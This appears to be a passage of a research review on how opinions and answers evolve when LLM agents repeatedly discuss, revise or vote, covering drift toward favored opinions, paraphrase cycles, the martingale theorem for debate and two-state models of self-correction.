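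When the two opinions were at least 0.3 apart, agents moved away from the peer's opinion in 5% to 24% of exchanges, depending on the model. In the groups of real agents, the gap between the most extreme opinions widened in 6% to 26% of rounds. It never widened when Dhayalkar replayed the same encounters with plain averaging.

On the false claims, the two smallest models behaved as the bias argument predicts. They drifted upward about as much on myths as on facts, which suggests that they were agreeing with whatever they read rather than evaluating it. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B also ended up endorsing the myths, in 83% and 88% of simulated runs. Their groups of 12 real agents finished at 0.73 and 0.79.

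The other four models rejected the myths. Confidence in the myths ended at 0.14 in real groups of Llama, 0.35 for Gemma-2 and 0.47 for Mistral, which was only just below 0.5. In the simulations, these three kept high confidence in the true claim. Drift toward what the model favors can therefore lead a group to the truth, if the model already favors the true claim. Qwen2.5-3B is weaker evidence for this, because its real groups ended below 0.5 on the true claim as well. Model size didn't determine the result, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted myths that the 3-billion one rejected.

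### Wording and networks

All four wordings gave the same number. In one, the peer just stated the estimate. In the others, the peer sounded certain, sounded unsure, or used a longer but neutral sentence. Dhayalkar then simulated groups that differed only in wording. The choice of wording moved the final mean by an average of 0.12 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.43 for Qwen2.5-3B. The largest shift was 0.85, nearly the whole scale.

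Length alone doesn't explain this. Averaged over all runs, the long neutral wording ended within about 0.1 of the short one for every model. Wording that sounded certain didn't make groups more confident, either. For seven of the eight models, it led to a lower final mean than the plain estimate did. But these results are all simulated, because Dhayalkar ran the groups of real agents with only the plain wording.

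The network had little effect on groups' final opinions. In the real groups, changing the network moved the final opinion on false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In the simulations, the network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final mean. Dhayalkar presents this as a failure of classical theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because if averaging conserves the mean, every connected network leads to the same final opinion. Better connections then only get the group there faster.

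In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents playing a game in which pairs try to name the same one of two words, using response probabilities taken from four models. Agreement took up to twelve times as long on the sparsest network as when any two agents could meet. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network, which fits the drift view well. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, a sparse network reversed the winner even though the agents had the same bias. "Tall" beat "short" in at least 99.5% of runs when all agents could meet, but lost at least 94% of runs when each agent had only four neighbors.

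In Dhayalkar's simulations, fixing a tenth of the agents at 0.95, so that they never updated, moved the final mean by at most 0.15 but often prevented agreement. Llama groups reached consensus in every run without such agents and in none with them.

### Does the bias stay constant?

The constant-bias argument can't explain one result in the table. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B drifted slightly downward on false claims, yet their groups came to believe those claims. At −0.025 per round, a Qwen2.5-7B group that started at 0.5 would fall to 0.3 in eight rounds, but the actual groups finished at 0.73. Dhayalkar attributes this to the models' overall upward drift. But a group discusses one claim at a time, so a tendency to drift upward on true claims can't push it toward a false one.

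A more likely explanation is that a single average hides differences in the bias. The drift figures cover 15 myths, but the groups discussed only two of them. The figures also give equal weight to every combination of opinions, including many that a real group would rarely reach. If the bias depends on the claim and on the group's current opinion, even the sign of the average may not predict which way a group will move.

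The effect of the starting point tells a similar story. With a constant bias, two groups that start 0.4 apart stay 0.4 apart until one of them reaches the end of the scale, and they end at the same point once both have. For four of the models, groups that started that far apart ended between 0.07 and 0.20 apart after 30 simulated rounds. A mixture of groups that had reached the end and groups still on their way could produce this. So could a pull that weakens as the group nears a target:

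m(t+1) = m(t) + k·(a − m(t))

Here a is the opinion the model favors, and k is the share of the remaining distance that the group covers in each round. Take a = 0.7 and k = 0.05. A group at 0.3 first moves by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, the same as in the constant-bias example. But each step is smaller than the last, so after 30 rounds the group is at 0.61, compared with 0.9 under constant bias, and it never goes past 0.7. Measuring only the first exchange wouldn't distinguish the two rules, although constant bias leads to near certainty and this rule leads to a mild leaning.

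Probine and colleagues found strong support for a pull toward opinions the model already favors. They had 30 agents exchange posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control, and compared how well several formulas predicted opinions in discussions they had not used for fitting. Adding a pull toward one fixed opinion cut the error in the predicted mean opinion by up to 88%. It improved predictions in eight of nine combinations of model and topic, and made them slightly worse in the ninth. At each step, the agents gave between 17% and 37% of the weight to the favored opinion and never more than 4% to their own opening opinion, although the prompts kept reminding them of it. The favored opinions lay between 0.35 and 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1. Probine and colleagues warn that the pull may partly reflect the prompts and the method of scoring posts, as well as the models' own leanings.

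In their formula, agents still average. They behave as if they were also reading an extra participant who never changes position. This can account for some of the results that Dhayalkar takes as proof that averaging has failed. Return to the agent at 0.5 that reads a peer at 0.8, and suppose the model favors 0.2. If the agent gives the peer a weight of 0.1 and the favored opinion a weight of 0.3, it moves to

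0.5 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.44.

Its realized weight is −0.2, which Dhayalkar would call repulsion, but the peer pulled it upward. Averaging and a fixed pull don't explain the exits that went against a model's solo movement, so something else must also be involved.

The large simulations deserve some caution too. The fitted formula predicted the real agents' next opinions better than DeGroot averaging did for all eight models, but Dhayalkar set the averaging weight at 0.5 in advance instead of fitting it, which made averaging easier to outperform. A prediction error too small to matter in one step can also build up over 30 rounds. Finally, the agents exchanged only percentages. In most summarize-and-revise loops, agents also read reasons, which could strengthen a wrong belief or expose it.

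### A favored opinion or a habit of agreeing

Upward drift can come from a model's tendency to agree with whatever statement it reads, rather than from a belief about the topic. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) separates the two by asking about each statement and its negation. A model that favors one position should reverse its answer, whereas a model that tends to agree will lean toward yes both times.

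They ran five-round discussions between two agents on 12 questions, from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi, with six models. The pairs usually came close to a topic-specific resting point after the first round, and agents that started farther from it moved more. This again fits a weakening pull better than a constant bias. The resting point was often near the opinion the model gave when nobody had assigned it one. Llama-3.1-8B also tended strongly to agree, Qwen2.5-7B tended to disagree, and GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast had almost no tendency either way.

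Brockers and colleagues also tested whether training causes the pull. They trained copies of Mixtral, an open model, on Telegram messages with different stances on climate change. The resting points moved toward the stance in the messages, which is more direct evidence that training causes the pull than a good fit is.

The pull toward the favored opinion was the largest influence in most of the models. In GPT-4o mini and Grok, the two most capable, the other agent's opinion tended to matter more. Those two models also changed their opinions least, so this may be because their pull was weak rather than because they were especially responsive to others.

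Newer models don't all drift the same way. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten agents with assigned personas discuss electric car subsidies for 20 rounds, measured their opinions with a six-item questionnaire, and looked for the formula that best described each of six models. A pull toward a common point fitted best only for Gemini 3.7 Flash, in four of five runs. Anchored averaging better described GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, while Claude Sonnet 5 fitted a rule that pushes opinions toward the two ends of the scale. When the topic changed to the four-day week, the common pull was no longer the best fit for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

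These labels are only approximate. Under anchored averaging, an agent with no peers to read would never change its opinion, yet the spread among Claude Opus 5 agents fell from 0.47 to 0.14 when they saw no peers. Still, the differences between models are large. After the same discussion of subsidies, the spread was 0.12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 5, so we can't tell much about drift in one model by measuring it in another.

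### Text that passes through a model many times

Repeated processing can change the tone, length and facts of a text as well as its opinion. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 agents. Each agent received the previous agent's text and had to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran the chains with six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, and scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

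For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the first:

final score = c + s × first score

If the output of one chain becomes the input of the next, and s lies between −1 and 1, the score approaches a resting point of c / (1 − s). With c = 0.4 and s = 0.2, it approaches 0.5. The pull toward this point is strong when s is near 0, because texts then end up with nearly the same score wherever they start. A bias that shifted every score by the same amount would give s = 1 and no resting point, but every combination of model, task and property had one.

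The pull was strongest for toxicity, which soon fell to nearly zero. It was also stronger when agents continued a text than when they rephrased it, so the model's own preferences have more influence when the task is freer. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini made them longer.

Results from a single step could be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after the first step but much more toxic after nine. A straight-line fit can also mislead because it gives a single resting point, whereas the positivity of texts from both Llama models split into two clusters.

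Facts can also disappear over repeated passes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one original news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten translations into Thai and back, the text described a bus receiving a $50,000 fine. After 100, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

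Llama-3.1-8B lost facts from news stories more than four times as fast when translating through Thai as when translating through French. Losses were heaviest when two models took turns and each round passed through four other languages. In that setup, a separate model compared each version with the original and scored its factual accuracy at 0.054 out of 1 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100, so nearly all the loss occurred in the first ten rounds.

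A stricter prompt reduced the losses. With almost no randomness in the model's output, factual accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds of translation through French and then held steady. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so stronger translators may do much better. The experiment also shows less about drift than the telephone chains do, because Mohamed and colleagues measured how far texts moved from their originals but not whether different originals moved toward anything in common.

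### Cycles and resting points

Some texts never settle on one wording. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The sentences soon began to alternate between two forms. In one example about the US Senate, GPT-4o mini wrote in round 7 that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard". The model changed this to "acts as a protection" in round 8 and returned to "safeguard" in round 9.

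Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier. Their score is 1 minus the average share of characters that differ, so 1 means a perfect repeat. GPT-4o scored 0.81, and Llama-3-70B, the least repetitive model, scored 0.60. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, but comparisons between all the rounds showed clear alternation.

The researchers attribute the two-step cycle to the fact that if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B. The instruction rules out repeating B, and the model already assigns A a high probability. When the researchers also showed the model the version before the current one and required the new text to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps. Translating texts back and forth, polishing them and clarifying them also produced two-step cycles.

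The cycles persisted when four models took turns and when the prompt varied at random. Replacing some words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Part of the repetition may come from the procedure. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the researchers kept the most probable one. Picking one at random instead weakened the cycle.

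GPT-5.5 behaved differently when Wu and colleagues had it revise abstracts of machine learning papers, which settled within a few rounds. They call this textual relaxation, by analogy with a physical system that returns to rest. At the default setting, the share of characters that changed in revision t followed

change ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

where t starts at 0. The first term shrinks by about 60% with each revision. The second is a floor of 0.7%, made up of small edits that continue after the text has basically settled.

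The prompts probably explain much of the contrast with paraphrasing. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, but Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid needless synonyms, which made it likely that the text would eventually stop changing.

With randomness switched off, the first revision in Wu and colleagues' study changed only about 6% of the characters, and later ones changed less, so each abstract stayed close to its original wording. They describe the settled text as one the model prefers, but they didn't test whether different starting versions of the same abstract would converge on the same wording. Their result therefore shows that many texts have a stable version close to the original, which is different from Dhayalkar's claim that groups end in the same place wherever they start.

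### What stable wording says about stable answers

An answer can stay the same while its wording keeps changing. The filibuster sentence made the same claim in every round, so a program set to run until the text stopped changing might have run forever.

Wording can also stabilize while the answer is still wrong. Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to keep every claim and number. If an agent in the gem puzzle polished its explanation under the same instructions, the text would soon stop changing, but it would still give the wrong total of 560.

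Wu and colleagues suggest ending a loop once the edits become small. That makes sense for polishing prose, but for a problem with a correct answer, someone still has to check the answer, for example by redoing the arithmetic.

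## The view that discussion leaves expected accuracy unchanged

On the third view, discussion does not consistently move agents toward the right answer or away from it. Some agents correct a mistake after reading their peers' answers, others give up a correct answer, and on average the two cancel. Choi and colleagues derive this from a simple model of how an agent changes its mind. If a language model's leanings decided where a group ends up, discussion should instead move the agents in a consistent direction.

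### Beliefs as counts

In this model, a question has K possible answers, and an agent's belief consists of K positive numbers, one count per answer. The agent answers at random in proportion to its counts. In the gem puzzle, an agent with a count of 2 for 595 and 1 for 560 would answer 595 with probability 2/3. (Formally, the agent first draws a list of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over such lists, and then draws its answer from the list. For a single answer, this gives the same chances as picking in proportion to the counts.)

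After each round, the agent adds 1 to the matching count for every answer it reads, including its own. If the agent with counts of 2 and 1 reads three answers of 595, its counts become 5 and 1, and its belief in 595 rises from 2/3 to 5/6. An agent that started with counts of 200 and 100 would hardly change its belief after reading the same answers.

Adding counts is correct Bayesian reasoning for an observer who treats every answer as an independent sample and wants to know how often the group gives each one. It is a poor way to find out which answer is right, because each answer adds 1 to its count whether the reasoning behind it is good or bad.

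### Why the expected belief stays the same

Let p_i be agent i's belief in the correct answer, meaning that answer's share of the agent's total count. The theorem has one condition: p_i must equal the mean belief of the agents whose answers agent i reads, itself included. If so, the agent's expected belief after the next round equals its present belief, which makes the belief a martingale. The proof has three steps:

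1. Agent i has a total count of S, of which p_i·S belongs to the correct answer. It reads n answers.
2. Agent j's answer is correct with probability p_j. The expected number of correct answers among the n is therefore the sum of the p_j, which equals n·p_i under the condition.
3. The expected new belief is (p_i·S + n·p_i) / (S + n) = p_i.

Suppose three agents all read one another and all start with counts of 2 and 1, so each begins with a belief of 2/3. The number of correct answers in the first round is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 1/27, 6/27, 12/27 and 8/27. Each agent's belief then becomes 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 or 5/6, respectively. The probability-weighted mean of these beliefs is 2/3, the same as the starting belief.

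Identical agents that all read one another's answers meet the condition in every round. They start with the same counts and add the same answers, so their beliefs never differ, even when their answers do. An agent that reads only its own earlier answers also meets the condition.

In sparse networks, an agent's expected belief generally changes from one round to the next. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, each starting with counts of 1 and 1, where only the agent at one end answers correctly. After they read their neighbors' answers, their beliefs in the correct answer are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent reads all three, whose mean belief is 0.383, so its expected belief falls slightly in the next round, from 0.4 to 0.394. The changes nearly cancel across the group, and the expected mean goes from 0.383 to 0.384. In a ring of agents with equal total counts,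 the expected mean doesn't change, because every agent's answer reaches the same number of readers.

### Neutral on average, locked in each time

Runs can end far apart even when their average never changes. Choi and colleagues compare their model to the classic illustration of this, the Pólya urn. The urn starts with two white balls for the correct answer and one black ball for a wrong one. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. A round of debate adds several answers at once, but the feedback is similar.

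Averaged over many runs, the chance of drawing white is 2/3 on every draw. Within one run, the share of white draws settles on a value that differs from run to run. The draws behave like flips of a coin whose bias θ was chosen at random from a beta distribution. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) uses this link in connection with language models. With two white balls and one black, θ has density 2θ between 0 and 1. Its mean is 2/3, but the probability that it lies below 1/2 is (1/2)² = 1/4, so in a quarter of runs most draws end up wrong.

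The first draws matter most. If the first ball drawn is black, the chance that the white share settles below one half rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and if it is white, the chance drops to 1/8. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, another ball changes the white share by less than one percentage point. Chance results in the early draws can therefore have a lasting effect, even though the process is not biased toward either color.

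To see this in real agents, an experimenter has to run the same group more than once. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) does so with populations of 720 agents choosing songs and measures how much the songs' market shares differ between "parallel worlds" with the same setup.

### How voting magnifies a small lead

The companion theorem concerns voting. Suppose N identical agents answer independently, and the correct answer is the most likely one, ahead of the runner-up by Δ in probability. If N is greater than K/Δ², the most common answer is correct with probability at least

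1 − exp(−N × (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

The probability that the vote picks the correct answer approaches 1 as N grows. The random gap between each answer's vote share and its probability shrinks roughly as 1/√N, while the correct answer's lead in probability stays at Δ, so the gap eventually becomes small compared with the lead. The correct answer only has to be more likely than each rival, so a 40% chance is enough if two rivals have 30% each.

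The formula gives no guarantee for small groups, and in the 40-30-30 case it applies only above 300 agents. With two possible answers, we can calculate the result exactly. If each agent is right 60% of the time, a vote is right 68% of the time with five agents, 85% with 25, and about 98% with 101. Voting magnifies errors in the same way, so if each agent is right only 40% of the time, a vote of five is right 32% of the time.

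This effect depends on independent errors, and discussion makes agents' errors more alike. In the urn model, if five agents each drew from the starting urn without adding any balls, a majority would be right 79% of the time. If they instead drew from the urn after a very long run, a majority would be right only 71% of the time, although each agent would still be right two thirds of the time.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express the loss as an effective number of voters:

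N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two agents' answers. In the urn model, ρ is 1/4 in the long run, so five agents are equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones. The group's vote can become less accurate even while the average agent's accuracy stays constant.

When a wrong answer leads, discussion raises the vote's accuracy instead. If the colors are swapped so that each agent is right one third of the time, a vote of five is right 21% of the time before discussion and 29% of the time after a long discussion. Whether the correct answer starts ahead or behind, discussion moves the vote's accuracy toward that of an individual agent.

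The martingale theorem is about individual beliefs and doesn't prove that debate can't beat majority voting in expectation, although *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as such a proof. The theorem's model allows debate to beat the vote on questions where agents tend to be wrong.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, found that debate outperformed voting on questions that a single agent consistently got wrong. They gave groups of five agents such questions from six benchmarks. Voting on the first answers scored 14.0% on average, and all-to-all debate scored 22.1%. They see this as evidence against the view that debate is unnecessary, and for such questions it is. But the urn model produces a gain of similar size without any tendency to move toward the truth. Testing whether the martingale theorem had failed would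 require comparing individual agents' accuracy before and after debate.

### Debate against voting on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction with groups of five agents, all copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmarks were 100 arithmetic problems, 300 grade-school word problems, medical and formal logic exams, two sets of commonsense questions, and a task in which agents chose the more helpful or less harmful of two texts. The agents debated for two, three or five rounds, either with every other agent or with only some of them on a sparse network, and then voted.

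| Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All-to-all debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All-to-all debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| All-to-all debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Sparse debate, 3 rounds | 72.2% | 67.9% |
| Sparse debate, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |

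Voting without debate had the highest average score for both models, and debate did worse with more rounds. Groups with a central aggregator did even worse on average. For Qwen, voting's overall lead came entirely from arithmetic and word problems. Voting scored 99% on arithmetic, against 76% after two rounds of all-to-all debate and 67% after five. On word problems, it scored 94%, against 89% and 83%. On each of the other five benchmarks, two rounds of debate equaled or beat voting, by 1.3 points on average. For Llama, voting also led on most of those five.

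Voting may do so well on calculations because wrong answers are spread over many numbers while correct ones are all the same. On multiple-choice questions, wrong answers are spread over only a few options. On one commonsense benchmark, single Qwen agents scored 78.8%. If every agent had that chance on every question, independently of the others, a vote of five would be right 93% of the time, but the actual vote was right only 80.3% of the time. Copies of a model seem to get the same questions wrong, which voting can't correct.

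These results contradict those of Du and colleagues, who found that debate beat voting on word problems. The studies may disagree partly because their programs extracted the final answer from an agent's text in different ways. Choi and colleagues had agents put their answers in a fixed format, and voting beat debate on word problems by 94% to 89%. When they scored word problems with Du and colleagues' method instead, debate beat voting by 75% to 67%.

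Tests on other groups gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on the word problems and all-to-all debate scored between 93.7% and 94.0%. Three GPT-4 agents did about as well with voting as with debate on four benchmarks, with debate slightly ahead on one.

To create mixed groups, the researchers gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, such as mathematician, lawyer and doctor. On word problems, voting scored 94%, compared with 80% after two rounds of all-to-all debate. Debate did slightly better than voting on the medical exam, by 84% to 82%. But these agents all shared one set of weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about groups built from different models.

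### Is individual accuracy really constant?

Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of individual agents, which is closer to what the theorem describes. They call the lines essentially flat. For Qwen, four of the seven lines barely changed between the first and fifth rounds of debate, but accuracy fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic, from 77% to 73% on word problems, and from 54% to 49% on arithmetic.

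Their chart also starts after agents have read one another's replies once. Single Qwen agents scored 81% on arithmetic, so the first exchange appears to have lowered accuracy by 27 points, far more than all the later rounds together. A process that leaves expected accuracy unchanged would not produce such a large drop. One possible cause is the limit of 512 tokens per reply, which could cut off an agent that comments on its peers' working before it answers.

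A more direct test supports the theorem. The researchers paused sparse debates on formal logic and ran the next round five times from the same point. Average accuracy across the five runs stayed within 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy before the round, for both models in all three rounds.

Even a flat average would be weak evidence that discussion leaves expected accuracy unchanged, because the theorem applies to each question separately and these figures average over a whole benchmark. If discussion reliably raised accuracy on half the questions and lowered it by the same amount on the rest, the average would be flat even though expected accuracy changed on every question. The drift view predicts this pattern for a model that favors the right answer on some questions and a wrong one on others. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), collapse varied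 about twice as much between questions as between models, measured in standard deviations.

*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a stricter test, which checks whether a model's current belief predicts how that belief will change. If the beliefs form a martingale, the current belief can't predict the change. Brockers and colleagues' agents would fail this test because those that started farther from a topic's resting point moved more.

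### Reasons, unequal influence and open-ended tasks

The count model leaves out the arguments that agents read. Liu, Chen and colleagues add them by letting an agent assign extra counts after it has checked its peers' reasoning. Its expected belief then becomes

E[p_i(t+1)] = p_i(t) + δ / (S + C)

where S is the agent's present total count and C is the total it adds in the round. The new term δ is the number of extra counts that the agent gives the correct answer, minus the number it would give if it merely followed its present belief. If an agent that believes in the correct answer at 0.6 assigns five extra counts, following its belief would put three of them on that answer. If it puts 3.5 there instead, δ is 0.5. Checking that can't tell good reasoning from bad gives a δ of zero, and the martingale returns.

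In experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the balance between corrections and new errors depended on the task. After one round of debate among copies of Qwen3-4B trained only to solve problems alone, 7.5% of agents' answers to a general set of math problems went from right to wrong, and 5.8% went from wrong to right. On problems from a harder competition, 3.5% went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Wrong answers to the general set were longer than right ones, and the researchers suspect that these long, wrong explanations dominated what the agents read. Training the model to judge conflicting solutions also made δ more positive.

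Another weak point of the count model is that every answer adds 1, whereas Bause and colleagues found that confident agents had more influence. If confident agents are also right more often, this alone produces a drift toward the truth, as Zhu and colleagues prove for agents that weight answers by well-calibrated confidence.

Under different assumptions, a rival theorem shows that debate can improve accuracy. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, treat each agent as inferring a hidden concept behind the answers it reads. They prove that debate beats the first vote if at least one opening answer fits the true concept better than any other and some further conditions hold. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theorems are compatible because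 they describe different situations. On their account, debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged when all answers carry equal weight, and improves it when a correct answer is recognizably better than the others. The remaining question is whether agents can recognize a correct answer when they read one.

The theorem also requires a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list, and that a judge's score for quality doesn't follow the counting rule. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping texts by meaning and counting the groups. They had agents summarize 30 news articles and found that the summaries' overlap with reference versions changed little over three rounds. However, a test this small can't show that the theorem extends to open-ended tasks.

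*When Debate Helps* (2026) treats the martingale as a null hypothesis, the result to expect if agents only mix one another's answers. This hypothesis explains why debate often fails to improve on a vote and why extra rounds can make the vote worse. It also fits Hao and colleagues' finding that helpful and harmful switches to a peer's answer nearly balance.

Large changes in individual accuracy need another explanation, and so do some changes in group accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the accuracy of groups of ten Ministral-3-8B agents fell from 27.7% to 18.3% between the first and second rounds on a hard set of word problems, then recovered slightly to 20.7%. Qwen2.5-7B groups improved every round on the same problems. Mixing alone would be unlikely to cause such a large drop for Ministral, since a group that is usually wrong should become slightly more accurate when its agents'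 answers become more alike.

The study examines 100 problems that Ministral agents solved when each revised alone but failed when they debated. On 56 of them, most of the debating agents were right in the first round. Revising alone also improved Ministral's accuracy every round, although the count model predicts no expected gain for an agent that reads only its own answers.

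## The view that repeated revision corrects errors

On the fourth view, revision raises accuracy because a model can find mistakes in a finished answer that it missed while writing. A worked solution contains steps the model can check, such as a sum it can redo. Accuracy rises if the model corrects more answers than it makes wrong, whether it revises alone or after reading its peers' answers. This would explain why the Ministral agents improved when they revised alone.

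### One model revising its own work

Take a model that answers a set of questions and then revises every answer, seeing only its latest version. Let A(t) be the share of correct answers after t revisions. Let p be the chance that a correct answer stays correct in a revision, and q the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. After the next revision, the correct answers are the ones that survived plus the ones the model repaired:

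A(t+1) = p·A(t) + q·(1 − A(t))

Accuracy stops changing at the value L for which L = pL + q(1 − L), which gives

L = q / (1 − p + q)

Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation gives A(t+1) − L = (p − q)·(A(t) − L). The distance to the limit therefore shrinks by a factor of p − q in every round, and after t rounds

A(t) = L + (p − q)ᵗ·(A(0) − L)

Suppose each revision keeps a right answer right with probability p = 0.95 and corrects a wrong one with probability q = 0.20. The share of right answers then approaches 0.20/0.25 = 0.80, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap. A share that starts at 0.50 rises to 0.575 and then 0.631, while one that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.875 and then 0.856, even though the model is four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The share falls because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one at 0.90, so the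 first revision spoils 4.5% of all answers and corrects only 2%.

This is the same equation as the weakening pull in the drift view, with L as the target and 1 − p + q as the share of the remaining distance covered in each round. The two views differ over what sets the target. In this view, it is set by the model's ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so it should be high wherever the model can check its work.

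The equation could also explain the flat accuracy lines that seem to support the martingale. If p − q is small, accuracy gets close to its limit after one or two revisions and hardly changes afterward. An experimenter can tell the two explanations apart by varying the starting accuracy. Under a martingale, expected accuracy stays at its starting value, whereas under the two-state process it approaches L from any starting value.

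### Choosing the starting accuracy

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-8B sets of answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct and had it revise them repeatedly. Accuracy on each task approached the same value from all six starting points, so the sets that started above that value got worse.

Some of the starting answers were artificial. When the model had produced no correct answer, the researchers supplied the reference answer, and when it had produced no wrong one, they cut a correct answer short. Completing a truncated solution may be easier for a model than repairing a real mistake. The test is still evidence against the idea that revision leaves expected accuracy unchanged, because accuracy fell when the starting answers were correct and rose when they were wrong.

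Yang and colleagues also estimated p and q from a single revision and used them to predict later rounds. They tested a selection of eight models and eight benchmarks for five rounds, prompting each revision by asking the question again. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones, though the researchers judged the match by looking at charts.

The prompt can change the limit. When they asked "Are you sure?" instead, Llama3-8B's accuracy on grade-school word problems fell over successive rounds and leveled off below its starting level. They attribute this to a drop in p, since the question makes the model less confident in correct answers too.

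At the other extreme, a perfect checker that preserves every correct answer makes p equal to 1. Accuracy after t rounds is then 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ·(1 − A(0)), which approaches 1 for any q above zero. With q = 0.20 and a starting accuracy of 0.50, it reaches about 95% after ten rounds. A thorough test suite for a program comes close to such a checker. Yang and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is more promising than revision without it.

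### Where constant rates mislead

The formula assumes that p and q stay the same from round to round. This is doubtful for a benchmark whose questions vary in difficulty, because the answers still wrong after several rounds are mostly ones the model can't correct.

Suppose that on half the questions, the easy ones, the model keeps every right answer and corrects half of the wrong ones in each round. On the other half, it corrects nothing and spoils a fifth of its right answers in each round. Accuracy starts at 50% on both halves. In the first revision, the model keeps 90% of its right answers overall (p = 0.90) and corrects 25% of its wrong ones (q = 0.25). If those rates held in every round, accuracy would rise toward 71%. Instead, it peaks at about 60% after two revisions and then falls toward 50%, because accuracy approaches 100% on the easy questions and zero on the hard ones.

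This example is extreme, and Yang and colleagues found that p and q barely changed over the rounds for Llama3-8B. But when Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks in *MarkovScale* to predict both rates for each question, they found the predictions too unstable to use and instead took one average per benchmark.

The limits predicted from those averages were close to the observed accuracy. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on five sets of math problems, they missed by 2.9 percentage points on average, and by 0.1 or less on three of the sets. But part of such a match can be automatic. In a long run, answers turn from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. If researchers count both kinds of change in the run they want to predict, q/(1 − p + q) reduces to the share of rounds in which the answers were right. Estimating the rates from one early revision, as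 Yang and colleagues did, is a harder test.

Wang and colleagues draw a practical rule from the equation, which is to revise only those answers whose chance of being right is below the limit. Revising everything can backfire with a strong model. QwQ-32B solved 85% of one set of competition problems at the first attempt. With up to 8, 16, 32 and 64 rounds of rethinking, it scored 87.5%, 80%, 75% and 80%. (One problem is worth 2.5 points on this set, so some of the movement is chance.)

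### Many long chains and one vote

A low limit can be enough if the final answer is chosen by vote. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model failed nine of them even with a majority vote over 128 separate attempts. The researchers then ran 64 chains on each of these nine problems. In every iteration, the model wrote a short report on the errors in its solution and then a corrected solution. After 80 iterations, the researchers took a vote over the last ten solutions from all the chains.

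The vote gave the correct answer on five of the nine problems. On two of these, the share of correct solutions rose from 18% to 80% and from 6% to 65%. On the other three, the share ended at only 40%, 25% and 20%, but the vote still succeeded because the wrong solutions were split among many different numbers.

Accuracy on the 20% problem quickly settled at that level. A limit of 0.20 means that the model was four times as likely to spoil a right answer (1 − p) as to repair a wrong one (q). On a yes-or-no question, where all the wrong answers agree, the wrong answer would outnumber the right one four to one.

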